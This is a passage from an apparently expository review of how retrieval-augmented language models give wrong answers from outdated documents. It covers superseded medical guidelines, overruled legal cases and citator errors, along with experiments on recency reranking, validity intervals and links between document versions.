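GPT-5.5, a stronger model released in 2026, was also vulnerable. Without documents, it answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly, but one outdated statement turned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine (89%) wrong. The paper does not specify the instruction for this test but reports the result alongside those for the "follow" prompt, so the 89% is probably best compared with the 66% to 91% for the open models, not with the 30% and 37%. GPT-5.5 also lost 12 of 46 right answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

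These rates show what can happen when the only relevant result is a one-line summary of an old rule. A real search returns several longer passages, and some may mention the change, but that would help only if the model acted on it, which is doubtful. In a separate test, Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. It still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had originally got right.

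### Start dates and end dates

In the flip test, the old and new documents contained different advice. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old rule ended. They kept the old document, the question and the two answer options the same, and changed only the date on which the user was supposed to be asking. The old answer was right on the earlier date and wrong on the later one. They scored each model by

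applicability gap = share of old answers while the rule is valid − share of old answers after it ends

A model that always switches scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers repeated the test with the end date added to the prompt, in either a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
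| Qwen 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, even the large models switched correctly on only 6 or 7 of the 50 reversals. Once the prompt included the end date, they switched on 47 to 50.

The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. If a document dates from 2019 and the user asks in 2024, the prompt doesn't show that the rule ended in 2022, so the model can only get that fact from its training. The four models had learned many such changes, since they answered 61% to 74% of the recent medical questions correctly without documents, but they rarely used what they had learned to reject the old text. Adding the end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, which the large models do well and the small ones do badly.

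The researchers also examined the two large models' internal calculations. They took the values a model computed for the question's date when the rule was valid and inserted them into its run on the later date. This shifted the model's preference strongly back towards the old answer, but doing the same for the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the model that produced this shift also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers, so they seem to handle comparisons in general. The experiment can't explain the failures with dates alone, because it used only questions the model already handled correctly, at most 20 per model.

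### One gun law at three dates

Since 1994, federal law has barred people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from possessing guns. In February 2023, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Rahimi* that this ban violated the Second Amendment. On June 21, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the government may temporarily disarm a person whom a court has found to be a credible threat to someone else's physical safety.

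In the previous section's example, Ask Practical Law AI answered "yes" for the Fifth Circuit even though it cited an article that reported the 2023 ruling. The correct answer depends on when the user asks, and Magesh and colleagues ran that test in March or April 2024, between the two rulings.

| Date of the question | Can the federal ban be enforced in the Fifth Circuit? | Source that settles it |
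|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Yes | The 1994 statute |
| April 2024 | No | The Fifth Circuit's 2023 ruling |
| July 2024 | Yes, if a court has found the person to be a credible threat | The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling |

The tool's "yes" would have been correct in January 2023 and, with a condition added, in July 2024. It was wrong only in between. An answer that followed the cited article faithfully would have been right in April 2024 but wrong three months later. If the article were still in the collection without an update, even a model that reproduced it accurately would now mislead the user.

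Test questions go out of date in the same way. Anyone who reran this question with the spring 2024 answer key would mark a correct response as a hallucination. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, checked the reference answers in three question sets and traced 86% of the annotation errors to changes since the answers were written. Dating every test answer and rechecking old ones before each run prevents most of these errors.

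### Old and new versions in the same search

A search often returns both the current version of a document and an outdated one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this situation by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software found sentences in which a fact had changed, and a language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them to test models.

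Outdated passages used to contain the right answer, unlike passages that are merely distracting. Every model in the table received seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. The other six were either all distracting, or five distracting and one outdated.

| Model | Right, none outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Right, one outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 15.9% |
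| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 4.6% | 54.3% | 20.9% |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one more than tripled the wrong answers in every model, but increasing the number of distracting passages from two to six barely affected Llama 70B. An outdated passage is probably more harmful because it contains a specific answer of the right kind, which gives the model two candidate answers.

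The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order depended on the model. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen 7B was right 42% of the time with the newer one first and 70% with it second. A developer who changes the model should therefore test the order again.

When Llama 70B correctly recognised that the old passage was outdated but not that the new one was current, it answered wrongly 36% of the time. When it recognised both, it answered wrongly 4% of the time.

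Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the outdated documents in HoH are older than the correct one. This makes the test easy in one respect, because a system could succeed by always choosing the newest document. The models still made these errors, even with the date of every passage and an instruction to prefer recent information. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Hu and colleagues tested newer models with web search on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 got 70% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. To find out why the models failed, the researchers reran each failed question with only the pages that support the right answer. If the model then succeeded, they put the other search results back. If it failed again, they attributed the failure to those results. For both models, most failures arose after the search had found the information needed, and misleading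 results were the main cause.

### Changing medical guidelines

Medical guidelines are convenient for studying outdated advice because their publishers issue dated editions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between an earlier edition and the latest one. They asked each question twice, once about the current guideline and once about the earlier one, naming its year. Two research agents, ToolUniverse and Biomni, could search the medical literature. The table shows the share of correct answers.

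| Model | Search tool | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search improved the answers about earlier guidelines in every comparison, but it lowered accuracy on current guidelines in two of the four. These are net figures, so the number of individual answers that changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is unknown. In one failure the researchers examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search then added documents that conflicted with it.

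A reviewer judging whether a doctor acted properly in 2018 needs the guidelines that applied then. A retrieval system that deletes each old edition when a new one arrives can't supply them.

A model given the right new evidence may still not fully update its answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline and asking them to update the advice. Of the answers from the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.0% reflected the general direction of the change and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included every clinically important part. Typical failures left out a condition, such as which patients the advice covers, or stated the recommendation too strongly.

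Some of these gaps may come from the test itself, since the prompt asked for a concise answer and longer recommendations were harder to reproduce in full. An incomplete answer can be safe, but when two physicians checked 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, they judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. Answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete answers hardly changed. The instruction is easy to add and helps somewhat, but the system must first find the new guideline, and this study did not test that step.

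### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest defence is to give newer documents a higher rank. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that takes the four best matches and scores each document d for question q as

s(d, q) = 0.5 · similarity(d, q) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · I(d)

Here r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the document explicitly mentions a replacement and 0 otherwise.

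In an invented example, an index covers 2006 to 2026. A 2018 guideline has a similarity of 0.85 to the question and an r of 0.6, so it scores 0.725. Its 2024 replacement has an r of 0.9 but uses different vocabulary, so its similarity is only 0.50 and it ranks lower, with a score of 0.70. If the new text includes a statement that it replaces the 2018 edition, the bonus raises its score to 0.80 and it ranks above the older guideline.

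The researchers indexed one current and two outdated documents for each question, then measured how often the final answer was wrong before and after reranking.

| Subject and model | With correct dates | With no dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen 7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

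With correct dates, error rates fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but more than half the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the gains were small, and GPT-4o did slightly worse in medicine. When the dates were wrong, the reranker never chose the current document. The error rates appear to cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the model would have missed anyway, so they are not comparable with the flip rates above.

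Giving more weight to recent documents can also push the correct one out of the search results. The search engine in HoH can reduce a document's score as it ages. Without this adjustment, the top five results included the current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. With it, the shares fell to 70% and 50%. The current document probably dropped out because more recently edited pages on other topics ranked above it.

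The right weight for recency also varies between collections. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) tested a recency score that halves after a set period, called its half-life. On a varied collection of software vulnerability records, ordinary similarity search never placed the newest relevant item in the top ten, while the half-life score did so 60% of the time. On another collection it reached 100%, but only with a weight tuned for that collection. A half-life of a few weeks might suit security alerts, but it would push most statutes far down the results.

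Always choosing the newest document fails when that document answers a different question. Hu and colleagues give the example of the record for the most Album of the Year awards at the Grammys. An outdated page from before February 2024 lists two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied with four wins each. A 2026 page lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. The newer page is accurate, but it covers only artists, and engineers receive the award too. A system that picks the newest page would answer "Swift" to a question about all winners.

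Republishing causes a similar problem, because a website can copy the old claim about the tie and give it a 2026 date. A deliberately deceptive page can also have a new date, but that is a separate problem from text written honestly that is now out of date.

For these reasons, recency is most useful for choosing between versions of the same document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests facts that change and later change back. It found that sorting all results by date could sacrifice relevance, though it notes that other designs may do better.

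### Validity intervals and links between versions

A more direct remedy is to store the period in which each rule applies. The system can then keep a document only if

start ≤ t < end

where t is the date the question concerns. A rule still in force has no end date yet. For the gun ban, the database would need two intervals in the Fifth Circuit, one from 1994 to February 2023 and another from June 2024. It would also need to record that the 2023 ruling did not bind courts elsewhere. A single "superseded" label on the statute would have hidden it permanently, although it is enforceable again.

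Once a system has a document's end date, it can either filter out the document after it expires or pass it to the model with the date attached. Filtering is safer for questions about current rules, especially with small models, which often ignored the end date in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. Attaching the date is more useful when the user asks about the past or when only part of the document has expired.

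Today's date is a sensible default for t, but a user may be asking about something that happened in 2023. In law, even the date of the event may be the wrong choice, because a later court ruling can apply to earlier events. A system that can't tell which date matters should ask the user or state the date it has assumed.

Validity intervals take work to maintain. Nobody knows in advance when a current rule will end, so an editor has to update an older record each time a new guideline, amendment or ruling appears. If the editor misses one, the old document still looks valid. This work is manageable for statutes, guidelines and software, whose publishers already track versions, but much harder for a folder of internal memos.

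Links between versions supply part of this information. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) shows why ordinary search needs them. In one example, an engineer asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The notice announcing the flaw matches the question closely, but the release note for the fix mentions only a new version number. The release note ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents, so a reranker that examines only the top few results would miss it.

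Bacellar's system searches in two stages. It finds the documents that match the question, then looks for later documents about the same flaw, drug or case that formally replace them. The search counts as successful if the top five results lead to the current answer and include the replacement for any outdated document they contain.

| Collection | Ordinary embedding search | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
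| Software security notices | 27% | 98% |
| Supreme Court decisions and the ones that overruled them | 17% | 93% |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6% | 77% |

The better search also improved the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly stated that no patch existed in 39% of its answers with ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage search. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also cites VersionRAG, a system that stores how documents change. It answered 90% of its test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

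These gains are much larger than those from recency reranking, but the tests are not directly comparable. Bacellar chose collections in which one document formally replaces another and both concern an identifiable subject. The method performed worst on the drug records because a question doesn't always identify which chain of documents it concerns. The method also treats a replacement as complete, but an amendment may change one paragraph and leave the rest in force.

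A developer with reliable version records should probably use intervals and links first, and use recency only to choose between the versions that remain. Many collections have neither intervals nor links, but the system can still print each source's date beside the answer and warn that it has not checked for later changes. This leaves the check to the user, but it avoids presenting a 2024 guideline as current advice.

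## Establishing how later decisions treated a case

Lawyers use "treatment" to mean how a later decision dealt with an earlier one. A court may follow the earlier decision, distinguish it (find that the facts differ too much for its rule to apply), criticise it or overrule it. A higher court can also reverse a decision, changing the result of that same case on appeal. A treatment error is a false statement of how one decision dealt with another, or reliance on an overruled decision as if it were still valid.

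Retrieval is prone to these errors because an overruled opinion, like *Plessy*, does not mention the decision that overruled it. The later court usually explains the old rule at length before rejecting it, so its opinion matches a search for that rule about as well as the original does. If the model receives only the paragraphs that describe the old rule, it can mistake the overruling decision for one that supports the rule.

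### An overruled rule in a valid case

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that states could not place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis, a much easier test for a state to pass.

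When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law after *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*, it gave *Casey*'s undue burden standard as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Casey*. The tool's list of sources even showed *Reynolds* with a positive symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator. A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* had been overturned would have found nothing wrong.

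The researchers ran this query as a trial before they wrote their test questions, so it does not count towards the tool's hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake. It cited three of its own articles. All three discuss the end of *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. (*Dobbs* also overruled *Roe*, the 1973 abortion decision.) The tool had therefore found documents that contained the correction, although the model may not have received the relevant passages.

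### Rules cited from the decisions that ended them

In other errors, the citation led straight to the decision that ended the rule. Lexis+ AI stated that if a driver can't produce identification, police may search places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, as establishing this, and cited *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* is the decision in which the California Supreme Court overturned *Arturo D.*

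The same tool reported that a Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, citing *Byrd v. State*. In *Byrd*, the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The tool's description of the law came from the opinion's facts and analysis, and left out the outcome.

A reader who opens *Lopez* or *Byrd* should discover the mistake fairly quickly, but one who opens *Reynolds* may not. A reader who sees only the citation gets no warning in any of the three examples. Filtering overruled cases out of the search wouldn't prevent these errors, because all three cases would pass the filter.

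### Impossible reversals and superseded panels

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research generated a false claim that *Davis v. State*, a 2017 Nebraska Supreme Court decision, had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision on federal law. A state court has no power to do that, and the Nebraska court didn't cite *Millbrook*. The same answer listed *Davis* as overruling *D.M. v. State*, so the model may have applied that case's treatment to *Millbrook*.

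Software could catch this error by comparing the two courts. It would have more trouble with another Westlaw answer, about a programme that took the interest on lawyers' pooled client accounts for charity. Westlaw's answer was that the Ninth Circuit had held this to be automatically a "taking" of the clients' property under the Fifth Amendment. A panel of the court had held that, but the Ninth Circuit reheard the case en banc, meaning with a larger group of its judges, and overruled the panel. Both decisions have the same case name and come from the same court, so a label reading "Ninth Circuit" would not distinguish them, and the database has to record which one replaced the other.

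### The 20 treatment questions

The Stanford test included 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated another that it cites. One question was how *Nassau Smelting & Refining Works v. United States* treated *United States v. Pfirsch*. The researchers drew the pairs from a dataset of Shepard's records and checked whether each tool described the treatment correctly, as "followed", "distinguished", "overruled" and so on. This table shows the number of answers in each category.

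| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 4 | 0 | 16 |

These questions make up a tenth of the test but produced almost a quarter of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations (8 of 34). Half of Lexis+ AI's complete answers were wrong, as were five of Westlaw's seven. Because there were only 20 questions, Lexis+ AI's true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61% (95% confidence interval, Wilson method).

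Retrieval still seems to have helped, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 16 of the 20 questions. If GPT-4 is a fair substitute for the tools' own models without documents, retrieval introduced at most four of the eight Lexis+ AI errors, because GPT-4 got only four questions right.

The result is surprising because LexisNexis owns Shepard's, so the company's records probably contained the answers. A tool could have looked up each pair of cases and reported the recorded treatment without reading the decisions. The questions were also easier than ordinary research in one respect, because they named both decisions and the answer was in the later one. A lawyer who asks whether a case is still good law usually doesn't know which later decision to look for.

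### Suppressed citations

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related legal claims. The tool described the doctrine correctly, with a citation, but then added without a citation an exception for when the facts supporting the original claim "fail of establishment".

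Magesh and colleagues found this wording in a 2003 Missouri Court of Appeals decision, which was among the search results listed below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled the decision on that point in 2004.

The researchers suspect that when the tool adds citations to a finished answer, it leaves out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. In their sample, it never cited a red-flagged case, although it sometimes discussed one. Thomson Reuters had published few details of the system, so this explanation remains a guess.

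The filter is presumably meant to keep bad law out of the answer. If it applies only to citations, it removes the case's name but leaves the case's rule in the text, so the reader has no source to look up for the statement most likely to be wrong. Magesh and colleagues call this behaviour dangerous for that reason.

Hiding citations to overruled cases can also make a tool look better in a test. Under the Stanford definitions, a true statement that cites an overruled case counts as a hallucination, but the same statement without the citation counts only as incomplete. A developer who wants to exclude overruled cases should therefore remove or label them before the model writes its answer, and leave the citation visible if the answer still relies on one.

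### Can a model recognise an overruling?

Labelling cases automatically requires a model that can recognise an overruling. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes a simple version of this task, in which the model must classify whether a short excerpt overrules an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested the same skill on whole opinions.

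The test used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from a list in the Constitution Annotated, a legal reference work. The list includes only decisions that a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling, so the test leaves out the harder cases in which a court merely limits or undermines an earlier rule. The models received the full text of each overruling decision, including any dissents, with a median length of about 17,600 words.

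Each model did three tasks. In the first, it had to name every case that the decision overruled, and a partial list counted as wrong. In the second, it had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and the correct answer was always "true". The third task reversed the two cases, so the correct answer was always "false". The table shows the share of correct answers.

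| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Even when given the right document, the best model missed at least one overruled case in more than a quarter of the decisions. Some answers were incomplete. In *Payne v. Tennessee*, for instance, the Court overruled two decisions, but a model named only one. Other answers named a case the Court mentioned but did not overrule. One model answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled a case from 1925.

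When asked to confirm an overruling, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times and "unknown" 3 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only about 5 times. For a system that labels cases, GPT-5's errors are more serious because they would mark overruled decisions as good law, while an "unknown" can go to a human editor. The perfect scores on the reversed question are weak evidence that the models can read legal texts, since a model can answer it from the dates alone.

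The models did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those before that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that is mostly modern text. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so its figures are rough.

Some of the results suggest that the form of the question mattered as much as legal understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases for 173 decisions but confirmed the overruling for only 100, which would be surprising if it had understood the opinions. Some models scored only 1% or 2% despite having the full text, which also suggests a problem with the setup, such as how the models handled the prompt. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

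The test also has no pairs in which the later decision cited the earlier one without overruling it. A model that always answered "true" would have confirmed every overruling, so the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly mark a valid case as overruled. A developer could add valid cases from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which gave models no documents and asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 decisions. It also included decisions the Court had never overruled. Running those questions with and without retrieval would directly measure the treatment errors that retrieval introduces.

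### How far human citators disagree

The established citators rely on teams of lawyers who read each new decision and label how it treats earlier ones, but their labels also contain many errors. The law librarian Paul Hellyer started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984. He collected 357 later citations to them that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite (Bloomberg Law's citator) had labelled negative, then read the citing opinions to check the labels.

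According to passages quoted in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), all three citators marked the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 instances (15%) and agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Ambrogi's *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite With Its Own AI Case Law Citator* (2026) gives overall failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. These include treatment that a citator missed, labeled neutral or positive, or labeled as the wrong kind of negative.

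Hellyer's sample contains only citations that at least one of the three services had labelled negative. It leaves out the many others, so the figures don't mean that a third of all citator results are wrong. Most of the labels also concern mild treatment, such as distinguishing a case, on which two careful lawyers can disagree. But some of the mistakes were serious. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that the Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases, and that each citator mislabelled at least one of them, with one mislabelling three.

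Using two citators reduces the risk. If Shepard's and KeyCite failed independently at the rates Hellyer found, both would fail on about 13% of the citations in his sample (0.33 × 0.38). The real figure is probably higher because an unclear opinion can mislead both teams of editors.

These disagreements also affect tests of AI tools. The answers to the 20 Stanford treatment questions came from Shepard's data, so a few of the tools' apparent errors could be defensible readings. Supreme Court decisions probably get more editorial attention than the ones in Hellyer's sample, and these disagreements are unlikely to explain 8 wrong answers out of 20.

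### Testing models as citators

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used Hellyer's judgments to test whether language models could do the editors' job. They removed the citations he considered ambiguous and kept the 239 for which they could obtain the later opinion. The models chose a treatment label, first from five broad categories and then from a longer list like the ones commercial citators use. If Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct.

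Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed list, with 67.7%. But two-thirds of the citations were of one broad type, "limited or distinguished", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored about 65% on the broad categories, only modestly below Gemini.

The totals also obscure the results for the most important category, overruled and reversed decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of these 30 treatments. On the detailed list, GPT-5-mini identified 13 of the 18 instances in which a court noted that another decision had overruled the case, but only 2 of the 6 in which the court overruled the case itself. Demir and Canbaz propose weighting errors by severity, with a penalty of four points for calling an overruled case "neutral" and one point for confusing two neighbouring categories. This is sensible for a citator,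 because the first error can make a lawyer lose a case, while the second may not matter.

Demir and Canbaz give two accounts of what the models read, so their results are hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues. The paper describes selected paragraphs about the cited case in one part and the full opinion in another. Selected paragraphs would make the task much easier. The 79.1% also can't be compared with the 67% implied by Shepard's failure rate, because Demir and Canbaz dropped the ambiguous citations and scored a different task.

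### Commercial AI citators

Several companies now sell citators built with AI. Ambrogi lists vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage, and in September 2026 the legal software company Filevine began promoting one as a rival to Shepard's and KeyCite. With Filevine's citator, the user highlights a passage in an opinion instead of looking up the whole case. It follows the citations to that case and searches for later opinions with similar reasoning, including ones that never cite it. Language models then compare the likely conflicts with the passage and write a report that rates how serious each one is.

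This design addresses weaknesses in traditional citators. A traditional citator links decisions through their citations, so it can miss a 2005 decision that contradicts one from 1985 without mentioning it. It also often flags a whole case when only one of the case's holdings is no longer good law.

Filevine's product manager told Ambrogi that a lawyer who validates one holding by checking a single passage might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another. The company's chief executive thought that highlighting the full opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested this. The collection also had no statutes or regulations at launch, so the citator could not show that a legislature had replaced a court's rule.

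The evidence for the product comes from Filevine itself. Filevine (2026) reported that its citator caught all 14 "silent" negative treatments in a set of cases, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. TechBuzz News (2026) attributed an earlier success rate of 99–100% to small-scale internal testing and said a white paper would follow later in the year. Fourteen treatments is a small sample, and traditional citators are not designed to find treatments of this kind. The reported result also omits false alarms, which matter because it is often debatable whether two opinions silently conflict. Filevine's larger evaluation, on 68 court filings, tested its brief-checking tool, not the citator. Ambrogi had not tried either tool when the article appeared.

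Filevine's product manager also compared the negative treatments that Westlaw and Lexis listed for one case. Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis listed 13, and he put the overlap at about 41%. He concluded that a firm with only one service might miss opinions found by the other. But those numbers fit 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total. If so, a firm with only Westlaw would have missed one opinion, while a firm with only Lexis would have missed 16.

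The established vendors also publish comparisons that favour their own products. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* reports that Shepard's provides substantially more analytical content than KeyCite, but the amount of analysis does not show how accurate it is. An independent test would give all the citators the same cases, include some with no negative treatment, and have lawyers judge the results without knowing which product they came from.

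### Adding treatment records to retrieval

A developer can prevent errors like the one about *Casey* without a perfect citator. The system can extract the name of every case mentioned in the retrieved passages, look each one up, and add the results to the prompt. The *Reynolds* passage would then reach the model with a note that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* in 2022. Checking only the cases the answer cites would miss the overruling, because the answer cited *Reynolds*.

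The note should come with the passage in which the later court announced the change, because a court may overrule one holding and leave the rest standing. Vanderbilt University's guide for legal researchers warns that a case may have received negative treatment on a different issue from the one the researcher is using it for, and that the only way to find out is to read the later cases. The two-stage search described earlier, which looks for decisions that formally replace the ones it has found, could supply those passages automatically.

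Simple rules can also reject impossible treatments. A decision can't overrule one issued after it, and a state court can't reverse the US Supreme Court. These checks need only each decision's date and court, and they would have caught both the Nebraska error and the claim that the 1914 case overruled one from 1925.

The lookups add cost and delay, and they require access to a citator. The most complete citators need a commercial licence. A developer without one can build a partial record from public sources, such as the list of overruled Supreme Court decisions in the Constitution Annotated. The system should then tell the user which courts the record covers, because a state case that nobody had checked would carry no warning even if it had been overruled.

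## Writing an answer that matches its sources

Even when a search returns current law from the right court, the model must still turn that text into an answer, and better search does little to prevent errors at this stage. Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine through their RAG pipeline, and an automatic classifier traced each of the 832 wrong answers to one stage of the pipeline. They then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell to 534, but the number the classifier attributed to writing the answer rose from 272 to 288.

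Most of those 288 errors (164) were misinterpretations, in which the model misused or misrepresented the retrieved text. Fabricated content accounted for only 53. These counts are rough, because the classifier matched human labels for the type of error just 40% of the time. It also attributed too many errors to the writing stage (122 in a sample of 377, compared with 93 when people labeled them). But it probably had the same bias in both runs, so bias alone is unlikely to explain why writing errors did not fall. Some questions that had failed because the model lacked the right passage may instead have failed at the writing stage once the model had it.

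### Misread holdings

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes presented another part of an opinion, such as one side's argument or an account of the lower court's ruling, as the holding. This table shows four examples from Magesh and colleagues.

| Case | Westlaw's answer | What the court did | Likely origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chizmar v. Mackie*, Alaska Supreme Court | Without a physical injury, patients can't recover for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis | Let the claim go to a jury | The trial court's ruling, which the Supreme Court reversed |
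| *Doo v. Packwood*, California appeals court | A covenant against running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable | Reversed a finding that the covenant was unenforceable | The trial court's ruling |
| *Bragg v. Linden Research*, federal district court | The court recognised users' full intellectual property rights in their creations in the online game Second Life | Took no such position | An announcement by Linden, the defendant |
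| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, Tenth Circuit | The federal statute on supervised release is unconstitutional | Rejected that argument | The defendant's argument |

A lawyer who relied on the *Chizmar* or *Doo* answer would be citing the case for a position the court rejected. The opposing side could discover this by reading the opinion to the end.

In some of these cases, the model may have received only the paragraphs about the lower court's ruling, which would make the search partly responsible. That can't explain *Bragg*, where the passage the tool cited reads "Linden announced that it would recognize" these rights. The model credited the court even though the passage named Linden.

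A model can also reverse a holding that the court states directly. In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud owed the banks. The law reduces that amount by the value of "any part of the property" that the victim gets back. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* as establishing that a lender gets back part of its loan when it receives the house that secured it. The Court held the opposite, because the property in question was the money the banks had lost, so receiving the house did not count. The false answer uses almost the same words as the holding, so the error is hard to catch by skimming the case.

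Other answers get the main rule right but change its limits. Ask Practical Law AI was asked about suing the United States for intentional wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. It correctly answered that the government allows some of these suits, but added that the officer must have been searching someone, seizing evidence or making an arrest. But according to the page it cited, the wrongful act "need not occur" during a search, seizure or arrest. Someone assaulted by a federal officer in other circumstances could wrongly conclude that they had no claim.

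The same tool presented a legal limit as common practice when it described dying declarations, which are statements by a person who believes they are about to die. It said that federal courts commonly admit them in homicide prosecutions but could in theory do so in any type of case. The federal rule of evidence allows them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so a prosecutor could not use one in a drug trial under that rule.

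Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers write legal documents for other lawyers, who already know how such documents work. A lawyer would know, for example, that a paragraph beginning "the trial court found" may describe a ruling the appeals court is about to reverse. The researchers suggest that developers store more information about each case, including its holding. A system could also label each passage as facts, argument, lower-court ruling or holding before the model reads it, although the labeling software could misread the opinion too.

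### When a document contradicts the model's training

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search returns a page that repeats the common myth that it does. A model that learned the truth in training must reject the page to answer correctly. If the page is correct and the training is wrong, the model should follow the page.

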